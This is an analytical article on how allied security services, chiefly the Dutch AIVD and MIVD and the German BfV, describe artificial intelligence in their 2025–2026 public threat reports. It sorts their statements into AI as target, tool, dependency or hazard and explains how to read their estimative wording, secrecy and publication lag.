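# How allied security services describe artificial intelligence in their public threat reports

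## What the security services publish and how to read it

A security service is a state body that investigates threats inside its own country, such as espionage, terrorism and foreign interference (covert or deceptive action by or for a foreign state to sway another country's politics, institutions or residents). Nearly everything it learns stays secret, but the services of many US allies issue an annual public threat report, an unclassified document or speech describing the threats they see. Artificial intelligence appears in several of the 2026 reports, mostly as something that hackers, propagandists or terrorists might use, and in the British report also as a possible danger in itself.

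The security services write these reports with access to intelligence that outsiders have not read. That is the reason to take the reports seriously, but it also makes them hard to check, because readers get the conclusions, usually without the evidence and often many months after the events.

### Types of service

A foreign intelligence service collects secrets abroad about what other governments can do and intend to do. Britain's is MI6, and Germany's is the Bundesnachrichtendienst. A signals agency, such as Britain's GCHQ, intercepts communications and other electronic traffic. A cyber agency defends networks, often as a branch of the signals agency. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, by the London think tank RUSI, summarises a lecture by the chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It reports that the centre managed more than 200 incidents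 affecting critical national infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that about 75% of them had links to states.

An agency's work affects what it can know about AI. A cyber agency sees malicious code and network logs, so it may notice when attacks become faster or more automated. A security service more often learns who recruits whom, or who buys what through which front company. Neither has an obvious way to observe how an AI model behaves inside the laboratory that trained it.

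MI5 is a security service in the ordinary sense. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026) describes it as Britain's "domestic security and counterintelligence agency". The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) is another. In *ASIO ASIC Annual Forum 2025*, its head, Burgess (2025), traced its founding in 1949 to the discovery that Soviet spies had penetrated Australia. Germany's Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution) shares domestic security work with separate state offices, which publish their own reports. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) is also a security service in this sense, although it may investigate threats to Canada from abroad as well.

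The Dutch arrangement is different. The General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) describes itself in its annual report (AIVD, 2026) as a combined intelligence, security and signals service, which it considers unique in the world. Its legal tasks include investigating dangerous people and organisations, vetting staff and gathering intelligence on other countries. The Military Intelligence and Security Service (MIVD) works alongside it for the defence ministry. The contents list of MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026) shows an emphasis on Russia, China, the Middle East, weapons proliferation and support for military missions.

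Australia's Office of National Intelligence (ONI) coordinates the country's intelligence agencies and writes assessments for the prime minister and other ministers. A statement from ONI is therefore an analyst's judgement based on many sources, whereas one from ASIO, the domestic security service, may come from a live investigation.

Security services of this kind generally leave arrests to the police. AIVD, for example, passes information to prosecutors and other authorities in official notices. It issued 93 in 2025, 20 more than the year before. At least eleven concerned suspected jihadist violence and gave the police grounds for arrests. A judge may later examine a claim that leads to an arrest, but claims shared with companies in confidential briefings usually get no outside test.

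### The latest editions

| Service | Basis | Form | Period covered | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVD (Netherlands) | Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, with a deadline of 1 May | Written report to parliament | Calendar year 2025 | 23 April 2026 |
| CSIS (Canada) | CSIS cites its commitment to transparency | Written report | 2025 | 1 May 2026 |
| ASIO (Australia) | Custom since 2020 | Speech by the director-general | No fixed period; about 16 months since the last speech | 24 June 2026 |
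| BfV (Germany) | Federal law on the protection of the constitution, at least one public report a year | Written report, which the interior minister presents | 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| MI5 (United Kingdom) | Custom | Speech by the director general, then questions from the media | No fixed period; about 12 months since the last speech | 13 October 2026 |

The Dutch date comes from interior minister Heerma's covering letter, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), which accompanied the report to parliament. The legal deadline appears in AIVD's *Beslisnota bij aanbiedingsbrieven Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), an internal note that asked for the minister's signature a week earlier. MIVD dated its report two days before AIVD's. The Canadian date, 1 May, comes from CSIS's announcement, *Canadian Security Intelligence Service releases 2025 public report* (2026).

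*The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026) reprints the ASIO speech under the date 24 June. The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO’s Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), published the next day, dates the speech to "last night". In Germany, the interior ministry and BfV presented a report on 30 June, and Fiedler (2026), a Social Democratic member of parliament, responded the same day in *Angriffe auf unsere Demokratie nehmen zu*. *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), a Reuters summary in Al-Monitor, dates the MI5 speech to 13 October.

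The written reports each cover a set year, however eventful it was. In a speech, the speaker chooses which cases to include, and the scope can change from one edition to the next. *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025* (Burgess, 2025), delivered on 19 February 2025, set out part of ASIO's outlook to 2030, whereas Burgess said earlier speeches had dealt with past and present threats. MI5's 2026 speech covers roughly a year, but only because its previous speech happened to be on 16 October 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2025, *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says*).

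Officials also make remarks at these events that are not in the prepared text. In Canberra, according to The Strategist, Burgess confirmed only in the question session that ASIO was in talks about reforming the terrorism threat levels. Someone who reads only the script will miss such remarks. The Reuters summary of the 2026 MI5 event mixes the prepared text with answers to journalists, so someone who relies on press coverage may mistake an improvised answer for a settled assessment.

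### What shapes the texts

Secrecy is the main constraint on what the services publish. Burgess told his 2026 audience that a royal commission and a court case limited what he could say about the Bondi terror attack of December 2025. To protect investigations and prosecutions, he also withheld the names of two men whom ASIO links to Iranian-directed arson. Straight after the Bondi attack, he ordered an internal review of an earlier ASIO investigation. ASIO's *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026) says the review is highly classified because it contains "details about individuals and sensitive capabilities". When the services make claims about AI, the details that would persuade a sceptic (which model, which group, how ASIO or MI5 found out) are also the most likely to expose a source. A claim published without them may rest on excellent evidence or on hardly any, and readers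 can't tell which from the wording.

Statutory reports also help make the services accountable to parliament and the public. Dutch law requires AIVD to account publicly for how it carried out its tasks, and the covering letters go to both chambers of parliament and to the two bodies that oversee the service. Vaste commissie voor Defensie's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) records that the Dutch defence committee sent the minister written questions about the MIVD report on 19 June 2026 and received answers ten days later. This scrutiny gives officials a reason to avoid claims they could not defend, but the duty to account for their work also means that many pages cover staffing, vetting and compliance. Speeches don't go through the same process, but their audiences include people well placed to notice a mistake.

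Security services also publish to warn people. AIVD writes that it publishes intelligence to inform government, companies and citizens and so make them more resilient. In 2025 it found that high-tech firms and leading research institutions often had adequate or good awareness of the espionage threat but struggled to work out which of their own risks mattered. Burgess directly warned private investigators and lawyers that ignorance would be no excuse if a foreign client used them to track someone down. He also described how ASIO officers called a foreign spy from the phone of the official she had tried to recruit. The Strategist includes foreign spies, holders of security clearances and potential recruits in the intended audience. Cases chosen for these audiences are likely to be real, but they are not a representative sample and cannot show how common a practice is.

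Security services' public reports can also support requests for resources and powers. In the foreword to the 2025 report of the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, interior minister Alexander Dobrindt promises to seek more people, better technology and wider powers for the service. Adnkronos' *Germany* (2026) reports that at the launch he pressed for "very rapid" action on a proposal to extend the intelligence agencies' powers. AIVD makes its case less directly. It writes that cooperation with private companies can grow further only if the law allows it, and the Dutch government is now revising that law. These requests don't make the threat claims false, since an agency facing a growing threat would ask for the same things. But a claim about AI that also supports a request for powers needs outside evidence more than one that embarrasses the agency that published it.

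### Words of likelihood

Intelligence analysts use estimative language, in which fixed phrases such as "likely" or "very unlikely" stand for stated ranges of probability. One published scale is the British government's Probability Yardstick, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment issues for use across departments.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
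| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

"Realistic possibility" is the phrase most likely to mislead. On this scale it means nearly an even chance, though in ordinary English it could mean one chance in ten. Burgess used the same phrase in 2026 when he assessed that an Iran-aligned group active in Europe might extend its networks to Australia's region. He gave no percentages, so ASIO may not mean exactly what a British analyst would.

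Threat levels are only partly estimates of likelihood. Britain's five levels use likelihood words, and ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) defines the current one, SEVERE, as "an attack is highly likely". The definition gives no percentage or time period, and without a time period nobody can score the forecast. Australia's scale mixes probability with evidence. The country is at PROBABLE, and the next level, EXPECTED, applies when ASIO has intelligence about a specific attack. Burgess complained that violence had become more likely than PROBABLE suggests, but he could not raise the level because ASIO had no such intelligence.

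Many statements about AI carry no estimative phrase. For example, AIVD writes that generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request) makes it possible to automate a growing part of a cyberattack with limited technical knowledge. This sentence describes a capability, but it does not report a case or indicate how often attackers do this. Verbs such as "can", "could" and "may" should be read the same way in every language, and a summary should not present a possibility from one year's report as an observed trend.

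### Target, tool, dependency, hazard

These texts describe AI as a target, a tool, a dependency or a hazard. AI is a target when someone is trying to steal or acquire AI knowledge, models, chips or staff. It is a tool when a state, criminal or extremist uses it to do harm. It is a dependency when reliance on AI products or foreign suppliers makes a country vulnerable. It is a hazard when an AI system could itself cause harm by acting outside human control, with no adversary directing it. The extreme form of this hazard is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

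The category of a borderline sentence depends on who or what does the harm in the sentence as written and what part AI plays in it, not on how severe the harm is. According to Al-Monitor, MI5 director general Ken McCallum named terrorists developing bioweapons as the greatest concern about the misuse of AI. That counts as AI as tool, because terrorists direct it. His separate remark that AI presents a risk in itself may count as hazard. If an enemy hijacks a company's AI agent, AI is again the tool. If a hospital is harmed because its foreign supplier switches off a model, the category is dependency. A sentence in which a criminal releases an AI agent and then cannot stop it counts as both tool and hazard, because the criminal misuses the agent and then loses control of it.

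The sentence must also be about AI. AIVD lists semiconductors and quantum technology among the Dutch knowledge that foreign states want. Semiconductors run AI models, but the passage does not mention AI, so it does not count as AI as target. AIVD's warning that countries can restrict access to technologies to exert pressure is close to dependency, but it is excluded too because it concerns technology in general. The scheme also excludes a service's own use of AI and the use of AI in defence. This removes AIVD's remark that generative AI can automate a growing share of cyber defence, and the only mention of AI in ASIO's 2026 speech, where Burgess lists it among the tools ASIO is adopting.

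### When a report is silent

We call a threat report silent on a subject only after searching the complete text in its original language, and we list the words we searched for. We do this because it is tempting to draw conclusions from what a service leaves out, especially under the heading of hazard.

Translations are not an adequate substitute for the original reports. The English version of the German report, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz's *Brief summary 2024 Report on the Protection of the Constitution* (2025), is only a brief summary, and AIVD published its English page on the 2025 report in mid-July 2026, nearly twelve weeks after the Dutch text. Press coverage is a worse substitute because journalists leave out whatever is not news.

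Even a proper search can return false matches or miss relevant passages. Searching the Dutch report for "AI" also finds every occurrence of "AIVD", so the search has to match the whole word. In the passage on automated cyberattacks, a line break separates "kunstmatige" from "intelligentie", and some software will miss the phrase. Dutch and German writers also form compounds, so a usable German search includes at least "KI", "Künstliche Intelligenz" with its inflected forms, "Sprachmodell" (language model) and "Deepfake", and, for the hazard question, "Kontrollverlust" (loss of control) and "autonom". The corresponding Dutch terms are "AI", "kunstmatige", "taalmodel", "deepfake", "controleverlies" and "autonoom".

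Finding nothing on a subject in a document shows only that the service published nothing about it there. The service may still have a whole team working on it. A directive from Dutch ministers sets out which countries and themes AIVD and MIVD investigate. Its contents are secret, although AIVD's research priorities appear in a public letter each December. Verfassungsschutz Berlin's *Bericht 2025* (2026), the report of one of the German state offices, says at the front that it does not mention every group under observation. Burgess said there were many other operations he could not discuss.

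### How old the events are

AIVD published its report on 2025 on 23 April 2026, when that year's events were about 4 to 16 months old. That delay may be tolerable in an account of espionage, since recruiting an agent works much as it did a year ago, but AI has changed faster.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures progress by time horizons: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) it estimated that these horizons double about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. Dividing the age of an event by 3.6 gives the number of doublings since:

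- 4 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.1 doublings, or horizons about twice as long;
- 16 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.4 doublings, or horizons about 22 times as long.

So the AI behind an incident in the Dutch AIVD's report was between one and four doublings out of date on the day of release. The figures for CSIS's report, released a week later, are nearly the same. Events in the German report were 6 to 18 months old, or between 1.7 and 5 doublings. McCallum could in principle speak of something that happened the same week, and the oldest events since the previous MI5 speech were about 3.3 doublings old. The gap keeps growing after publication. By early December 2026, the events in AIVD's report were 11 to 23 months old, or roughly three to six doublings.

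The estimate is rough. It applies a recent rate to the whole of 2025, when progress may have been slower, and the publication date understates the delay when editors close the text early, as the Berlin office did with its February 2026 deadline. More important, METR measures what models can do on software tasks, and hostile states and criminals do not adopt each new model the month it appears. The lag therefore weakens some claims far more than others. A report that hackers used AI to write convincing phishing messages in 2025 is still good evidence that they did, but its claims about what AI cannot yet do for an attacker may be out of date before it is published.

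## The Dutch annual reports

AIVD's report on 2025 has six passages on AI, none longer than two sentences. Four are about cyberattacks or disinformation, one is about cyber defence and one is about the Chinese AI program DeepSeek. Because there are few enough to examine one by one, the report is a good worked example of sorting statements about AI into target, tool, dependency and hazard. The report by MIVD, the military service, has seven passages on AI. Two concern nuclear weapons and military escalation, which AIVD does not connect with AI.

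### Crown jewel, weapon and shield

The AIVD assesses a threat together with the interests at stake and the country's resilience, because the same threat does less damage to a well-prepared country. The report's technology chapter follows this scheme, describing technology as a valuable asset that other states want, a weapon they use and a defence against them.

The crown jewels are the specialised knowledge and products of Dutch companies, research institutions and government bodies. AIVD does not mention AI among them. It first mentions AI under weapons, where it says that attackers need only limited technical knowledge to automate cyberattacks with AI, and that automation also lets them attack faster and on a larger scale. The paragraph is about states, and a state with trained hackers would benefit from the speed and scale. But the lower skill requirement matters more for criminals and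 amateurs, whom AIVD does not mention there.

AIVD makes the same point about cyber defence under "shields", but does not estimate whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. It calls the contest unequal in the cyber chapter, and attributes this to state attackers operating under different laws rather than to better AI.

The cyber chapter also contains the firmest general statement about AI, which is that it is considerably speeding up the development of new means and methods of attack. The Dutch sentence has no "can" or "may", so it counts as an observation, though AIVD gives no attacker, case or figure to support it. Nearby, AIVD writes that more and more attackers use automation, for instance to search systems for weaknesses or to hit several targets at once, and that attackers are exploiting previously unknown software flaws faster. AI might explain part of both trends, but AIVD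 does not make that connection.

AIVD describes several cyber incidents in some detail, and AI plays no part in its account of any of them:

- A Russian group that the Dutch services call LAUNDRY BEAR stole the work contact details of Dutch police staff.
- Attackers used unknown flaws in Citrix NetScaler, software that lets staff work from home, against the Public Prosecution Service and disrupted its daily work.
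- The Chinese group SALT TYPHOON collected information from telecom networks for almost two years before anyone noticed.
- Hackers working for states took over messaging accounts by posing as an employee or chatbot of Signal or WhatsApp and asking the victim to enter a code.

In the last case the chatbot was only a disguise.

AIVD makes general statements about AI and describes specific attacks, but it describes no attack that used AI. Attackers may still do well enough with older methods, AIVD may know of attacks with AI that it cannot describe, or AI may leave too little trace on a victim's network for investigators to recognise it. The advice in the report fits the first explanation best. AIVD quotes the national cybersecurity assessment, to which it contributes, as finding that many incidents come from neglected basic security. The report therefore advises the average organisation to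 start with the basics and not fixate on the complexity of the threats.

### Russian cyberattacks and disinformation

Only one passage ties AI to the current operations of a named country. AIVD and MIVD observe that Russia's ability to carry out cyberattacks is growing, and that Russian attackers can work at a high pace, partly because they can automate some of the work, including with AI. In this account, automation is only one cause of the high pace and covers only part of the work, and AI is only one way of automating it. AI's contribution could therefore be small even if the statement is correct.

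The two services investigate Russia together, and the MIVD's report contains almost the same sentence about AI in Russian cyberattacks as the AIVD's. The two reports therefore count as one source for this finding.

The passage on disinformation is weaker. According to AIVD, the increasing use of AI can help Russia improve the quality and volume of its disinformation campaigns. AIVD states the increase as a fact, without specifying whether it means use by Russia or by everyone, but presents the effect on the campaigns only as a possibility. It doesn't name a campaign that used AI, and the one technique it describes doesn't need AI. Russian state media and social media accounts report on demonstrations in countries such as the Netherlands and exaggerate their size and importance, so that a Russian audience sees large Western crowds opposing military aid to Ukraine.

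### How China acquires knowledge

Foreign states try to obtain Dutch technology both openly, through partnerships, investments and takeovers, and in secret. According to AIVD, the better the Netherlands and the EU protect themselves against legal but unwanted acquisitions, the more these states turn to espionage. A rise in espionage cases could therefore be a sign that the legal protections are working, although AIVD does not say so.

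AIVD and MIVD disrupted several attempts to acquire knowledge or technology in 2025. Through their investigations, they also learned about concealed investments, evasion of export restrictions and the theft of trade secrets through espionage, including hacking. AIVD does not attribute these three methods to a particular country.

A separate chapter gives more detail on China. AIVD writes that China produces much of its knowledge through its own high-quality research, but also recruits Western researchers and sends Chinese students and researchers to the West to learn things they can later apply at home. Those routes can be entirely legal. The Chinese intelligence services also approach people and build networks in the Netherlands, and Chinese hackers break into companies for economic purposes. Chinese law obliges citizens, companies and organisations to help with intelligence work, even outside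 China, so the state can use it against Chinese people living abroad.

AIVD also warns Western institutions that China may put pressure on the Chinese researchers they work with. In the Dutch sentence, AIVD puts the word for "can" in brackets: "onder druk gezet (kunnen) worden". This means both that China does this and that it could, so readers cannot tell how often it happens. Any joint project may leak if pressure is routine, but if it is rare, a research group that treats every Chinese colleague as a risk would do more harm than good.

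AIVD does not name any AI company as a target, or name AI as a field that China wants to learn about from the Dutch. Its examples of Dutch expertise are semiconductors and quantum technology. Press coverage was equally general. *AIVD continues to warn against knowledge theft*, published by Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes the targets as "scientific and technological knowledge". Dutch prosecutors have brought cases over chip technology, but AIVD describes no comparable case for AI.

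This is only weak evidence that Dutch AI companies are safe, because AIVD believes that the Dutch and their allies probably detect and stop only a small part of Chinese cyberattacks in time. Companies that develop AI therefore have reason to take the general warning seriously, but the report gives them little help in deciding what to protect. AIVD leaves that choice to the companies, and notes that some respond with broad measures they cannot realistically carry out or afford.

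Since May 2025, Dutch law has allowed the prosecution of people who leak sensitive information that is not a state secret, provided the leak could seriously harm Dutch interests. Privately held AI know-how would rarely be a state secret, so the change could matter for AI companies, though AIVD does not discuss how it would apply to them.

DeepSeek is the only AI product that AIVD names. China is behind the West in some fields, such as making the most advanced chips, but AIVD writes that it can still achieve remarkable things. Its example is DeepSeek, which surprised the world by competing with the most advanced Western programs even though its makers used less advanced chips. The example directly follows the sentences on how China obtains sensitive Western knowledge, but AIVD does not claim that DeepSeek's makers stole theirs. It also does not warn Dutch users against DeepSeek or draw conclusions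 about export restrictions on chips.

### Sorting the six passages

| Page | What AIVD writes about AI | Observation or possibility | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Generative AI makes it possible to automate a growing share of cyberattacks with limited technical knowledge | Possibility | Tool |
| 15 | Generative AI can automate a growing share of cyber defence | Possibility | None: defensive use |
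| 35 | AI considerably speeds up the development of new attack methods | Observation | Tool |
| 40 | Russian attackers can automate some of their work, including with AI | Observation of a capability | Tool |
| 44 | Increasing use of AI can help Russia improve the quality and volume of disinformation | Possibility | Tool |
| 46 | DeepSeek held its own against the best Western programs despite less advanced chips | Observation | None: no harm involved |

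Four passages describe AI as a tool, and none describe it as a target, dependency or hazard. Two other passages fall outside the scheme. Of the four tool passages, two are observations and two are possibilities.

The AIVD passage on DeepSeek was the hardest to classify. It praises a competitor, which fits none of the four categories. It would count as "AI as target" if AIVD had written that DeepSeek's makers stole Western models, or as "dependency" if AIVD had warned that Dutch organisations were coming to rely on DeepSeek.

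A looser coder might count the excluded remarks about restricted access to technologies and about semiconductors, which would add one dependency and one target. The total for hazard would still be zero, because AIVD never writes about an AI system acting on its own. The word "controleverlies" (loss of control) does not occur in the Dutch text, and "autonoom" (autonomous) occurs once, in a sentence about the ability of the Netherlands to make its own strategic choices.

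The extremism chapter (pages 20 to 30) adds nothing to the totals. Searches for "AI", "kunstmatige", "taalmodel", "deepfake" and "chatbot" find no matches, which is a little surprising because much of the chapter is about online activity. People under 24 now make up a third of the jihadists AIVD investigates, and young jihadists post, manage and spread propaganda on a large scale. AIVD also describes a new "nihilistic" violent extremism, whose followers radicalise in online groups that share images of extreme violence and abuse. The chapter does not mention AI-generated propaganda or chatbots that help plan attacks. AIVD attributes the spread of jihadist ideas to how easy they are to find on social media and to the young people who post them.

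### The military service's report

MIVD's public report on 2025, also an annex in the Dutch parliamentary papers, contains a broader and more worried statement about AI than anything in AIVD's. MIVD writes that the world is on the eve of a technological revolution in AI, quantum computing and bioscience, whose consequences nobody can yet foresee. It makes this statement when discussing the risk of war with Russia. MIVD argues that what restrained both sides in the Cold War is now largely missing: a clear division into two blocs, working arms control, a shared understanding of deterrence, and regular channels for talks. It adds the technological revolution to these concerns and sees a real risk of unintended escalation that would be difficult to control.

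The next page covers nuclear weapons. The service believes a new arms race has begun and will be harder for governments to restrain than the last one, for three reasons: there is no effective arms control, China may become a third nuclear superpower, and AI and quantum computing could affect how states make nuclear decisions.

This is the closest either Dutch report comes to describing AI as a hazard, but the MIVD does not explain what the effect on nuclear decisions would be. AI would be a hazard if a system misread a warning and set off a launch that nobody wanted, but a tool if a state used it to find its opponent's missiles and the opponent then felt it had to fire first. The sentence allows either reading, so it belongs in neither category. The remark about unforeseeable consequences also belongs in neither, because it expresses uncertainty about three technologies at once and does not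 describe a particular harm.

Three other passages fall under AI as tool. The first is the joint finding on Russian cyberattacks. In the second, MIVD writes that China gives priority to AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as military trump cards. This passage counts because a trump card is meant to be used against an opponent, though MIVD does not describe a weapon or an attack. The third is a general remark that the rapid rise of technologies such as AI intensifies the growing overlap between foreign and domestic threats. The last two of the seven passages concern MIVD's own work, including its first internal AI applications, and fall outside the scheme. The totals are three for tool, none for target, dependency or hazard, and four outside the scheme.

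MIVD does not mention AI when it explains why Chinese hackers have improved. It credits organisation, specialist knowledge and a large network of companies and research institutes, though AI may well have helped too. It estimates that China is now probably level with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities. MIVD says the Chinese army reorganised its cyber units in 2024 and brought their technical capabilities together, which allowed hackers to adapt their tools constantly and react quickly to opportunities. It also found that several parts of one Chinese army unit were competing to find flaws in the same type of network device. MIVD's account of technology theft resembles AIVD's. It adds aerospace, but not AI, to the list of Dutch expertise under threat, and names Russia, China and Iran as the countries behind espionage and covert takeovers.

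The MIVD report uses the English words "artificial intelligence" in Dutch sentences in its passages on unforeseeable consequences and on Chinese trump cards, so a search for "AI" and "kunstmatige" misses both. In two other places it misspells the Dutch term as "kunstmatige intelligente", which a search for the full phrase "kunstmatige intelligentie" would also miss.

### What the services publish elsewhere

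The Dutch services write more about AI outside their annual reports. On 15 February 2023, AIVD published guidance titled "AI systems: develop them securely", which advises people who build AI on the security of the systems themselves. The annual report three years later does not cover that subject.

In December 2024, AIVD, MIVD and the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security published a joint analysis devoted entirely to AI. The covering letter, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024), summarises its main conclusion, that AI very probably ("zeer waarschijnlijk") strengthens existing threats, and mentions that AI also offers opportunities to protect national security. The analysis covers far more than the cyberattacks and disinformation of the annual report, examining AI's effect on six national interests: territorial,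 physical, economic and ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. AIVD does not use "zeer waarschijnlijk" in any of its six later passages, though it does use the phrase in the annual report about North Korean hacking and Chinese malware.

The report on 2024 is harder to compare. AIVD's *Threat against the Netherlands remains high, uncertainty regarding world order*, an English summary of that report, does not mention AI. It covers Russian sabotage, a Chinese cyberattack on a Dutch defence network, extremist violence and the intelligence teams of criminal gangs. In the foreword to the Dutch text, AIVD lists technological leadership as one of its own aims, not as a threat.

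The summary's omission of AI does not show that AIVD discovered AI only in 2025. A similar summary of the 2025 report could easily leave out AI too, because a journalist who read only the director-general's foreword and the key points at the start of the chapters would miss all six passages that mention it.

The letter to parliament on AIVD's plans for 2026 does not mention AI either. F. Rijkaart, then interior minister, signed it on 18 December 2025. AIVD has a budget of €544 million, and the letter lists its priorities as Russia, China, criminal networks, terrorism and extremism, economic security, and weapons of mass destruction. The letter's closest references to AI are a promise to investigate unwanted transfers of knowledge and technology to states such as China and Russia, and the ambition to become and remain a technological leader. Work on AI could fit under several of these priorities.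 The full plan is secret, and only the parliamentary committee that oversees the services receives it.

The most recent of these publications is a warning that AIVD issued on 24 September 2026 with the headline "AI is accelerating and amplifying threats: immediate action is necessary". The idea that AI amplifies existing threats was already in the December 2024 analysis, and the claim that AI speeds up the development of attacks was in the April 2026 annual report. The call for immediate action against cyberattacks on the government and society is new. In April, AIVD gave AI a few sentences in a long report and recommended getting basic security in order. By September, it considered AI urgent enough for a separate public warning. Someone who follows only the annual reports may not learn of that change until the next edition, which AIVD has to publish before 1 May 2027.

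## The German and Austrian annual reports

The German interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) publishes the federal report, *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025*, and the BfV supplies most of the findings. The report's only section with AI in its heading is about Islamists, whereas the Dutch AIVD left AI out of its chapter on extremism. Unlike either Dutch service, the BfV also describes AI as a target. Two sentences in the espionage chapter list it among the technologies that foreign states want, though neither mentions a company that develops it. Most of what the BfV writes about AI is general, and its clearest named case is an article in a jihadist online magazine.

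### Why Germany has several reports

The German constitution assigns domestic security work to both the federation and the states, so each of the sixteen states has its own office. The law requires these offices to cooperate with each other and with the BfV, which acts as the central office. Ministerium des Innern Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Verfassungsschutzbericht des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen über das Jahr 2025* describes one of them, a department of the state's interior ministry that is separate from the police and had 610 posts and a budget of about €24 million in 2025. The BfV had 4,649 staff and about €551 million. North Rhine-Westphalia's report covers events elsewhere only where readers need them to understand what happened in the state.

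The BfV gathers the findings for its federal report together with the state offices, so the federal and state reports are not independent sources. A claim about AI that appears in both may come from a single investigation. The same problem arose with the joint Dutch finding on Russian cyberattacks.

German offices have to be careful about whom they name. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the service may report on a group only if it has weighty factual grounds for suspicion, the public has an interest in knowing, and publication is proportionate. A group named in the federal report normally loses its tax privileges, at least at first, and some groups go to court. The publisher of the newspaper *junge Welt* sued over its inclusion in earlier federal reports, and a Berlin court dismissed the case in July 2024. A general sentence about AI gives nobody a comparable reason to sue, so these statements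 are not subject to the legal challenges that act as a check on much of the rest of the report.

### Extremist propaganda and recruitment

The BfV calls the growing spread of AI-generated far-right music a new phenomenon. AI reduces the time, equipment and staff that extremists need to produce songs, lyrics and pictures for social media, and lets them react to political events at once. The BfV regards music as an easy way into the scene for young people, so making songs easier to produce could draw more of them in. But it names no song, band or channel and does not estimate how many AI songs there are. It counted 362 live far-right music events in 2025, up from 307 the year before, so AI songs had evidently not displaced live music.

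The section on Islamists is about a page long and is one of its chapter's six focus topics. The BfV writes that various Islamists already use AI to produce striking images and videos with little effort, including deepfakes. It defines deepfakes as images or videos of real people that AI has generated or altered. Deepfakes became harder to recognise as fake during 2025. The makers often use existing social tensions or inequalities to stir the emotions of the people affected, and use animations and cartoons to reach young people.

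The BfV sees a great danger in chatbots that recruit. It writes that chatbots *can* contact individuals on social media and messaging services and introduce them to Islamist ideas. It then states, without the "can", that a personal relationship often develops from shared interests and that concrete advice on what to do follows. "Often" suggests that the BfV has seen this several times, but it describes no chatbot, operator or recruit. The account also fits poorly with the preceding section on online radicalisation, where the BfV writes that young jihadists usually look for contacts and material themselves rather than being passive victims of recruiters. A chatbot could still influence someone who went looking for it, which may be the more realistic danger.

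The named case concerns Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISPK), the Afghan branch of Islamic State (IS). In June 2025 its official media office published issue 46 of the English-language magazine *Voice of Khurasan*, with an article urging readers to engage with AI. The article assessed the advantages and drawbacks of several AI products, including ChatGPT and Brave Leo. The BfV considers ISPK especially relevant to German security because the group repeatedly threatened attacks on Germany in 2025, with the Oktoberfest among the possible targets.

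The magazine is better evidence than the rest of the section because a researcher can look for it and check what it contains. It shows that a terrorist group was comparing ordinary commercial AI products by mid-2025, but not what its followers then did with them. The BfV also writes that IS has long used AI in its propaganda to design images and videos, recruit, and get around the deletion of content, but it gives no examples.

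Other findings in the same chapter make AI look less important. The volume of jihadist propaganda fell in 2025, which would be surprising if AI had made it much easier to produce. The BfV also saw far fewer posts that clearly belonged to IS or al-Qaida, so a possible explanation is that some propaganda became harder to recognise. Most of the propaganda spread through nashids, religious chants that often serve as background music for apparently harmless posts. Two new German-language media outlets close to IS also appeared. Both translate IS material, which AI does well, but the BfV does not say whether they use AI.

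AI is also absent from the BfV's accounts of attacks. The Islamist attackers in Munich, Berlin, Bielefeld and Essen in 2025 used a car or knives. In Bremerhaven, police arrested two men suspected of planning an attack and found bomb-making instructions on one man's phone. The instructions came from a media outlet that IS promotes, not from a chatbot.

### AI among the technologies foreign states want

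The espionage chapter first mentions AI under proliferation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and of the goods and knowledge needed to make them. The BfV writes that foreign states trying to buy or otherwise obtain technology focus particularly on technologies with military uses, such as AI or quantum technology. The statement is an observation in which AI is the target. The BfV does not specify here whether these states want models, chips, software or trained people.

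In the second reference, the BfV describes China's system for acquiring technology and knowledge, which is meant to make the country the world's technological leader by 2049. It writes that quantum technology, AI, biotechnology, hypersonic technology and surveillance technology also become available to the Chinese military and arms industry. This is a weaker example of AI as a target because the sentence describes what happens to technologies inside China, and only the surrounding paragraphs make clear that the system draws on Germany.

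Those paragraphs are more useful to an AI company or research group than the sentence itself, because they set out the routes:

- Chinese companies buy German firms or enter joint ventures with them. The number of purchases with Chinese involvement in Europe recently rose again after years of decline.
- The Chinese state uses visiting researchers, some of whom have contractual obligations through scholarships from the China Scholarship Council. It offers them money and careers, but also applies political pressure.
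- German and other non-Chinese researchers pass on knowledge to people they have known for years, or in return for money.
- Intelligence officers approach promising people at academic events or on LinkedIn, often through front organisations, and then usually meet them in China or a third country.

Many of these routes are legal, and the BfV writes that German research institutions often underestimate the risk.

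AI is prominent in the overview, but the detailed sections on proliferation do not list it among the technologies that Chinese and Russian buyers seek. According to the BfV, China's military procurement in Germany currently concentrates on satellite technology and advanced maritime technology. Russian buyers want goods for weapons of mass destruction, military space programmes and quantum technology, and in 2025 showed more interest in conventional arms and maritime goods. AI may be missing because know-how and software move through research partnerships and leave few customs records, or because the overview names it as an obvious example of advanced technology and not as something the BfV has seen buyers pursue.

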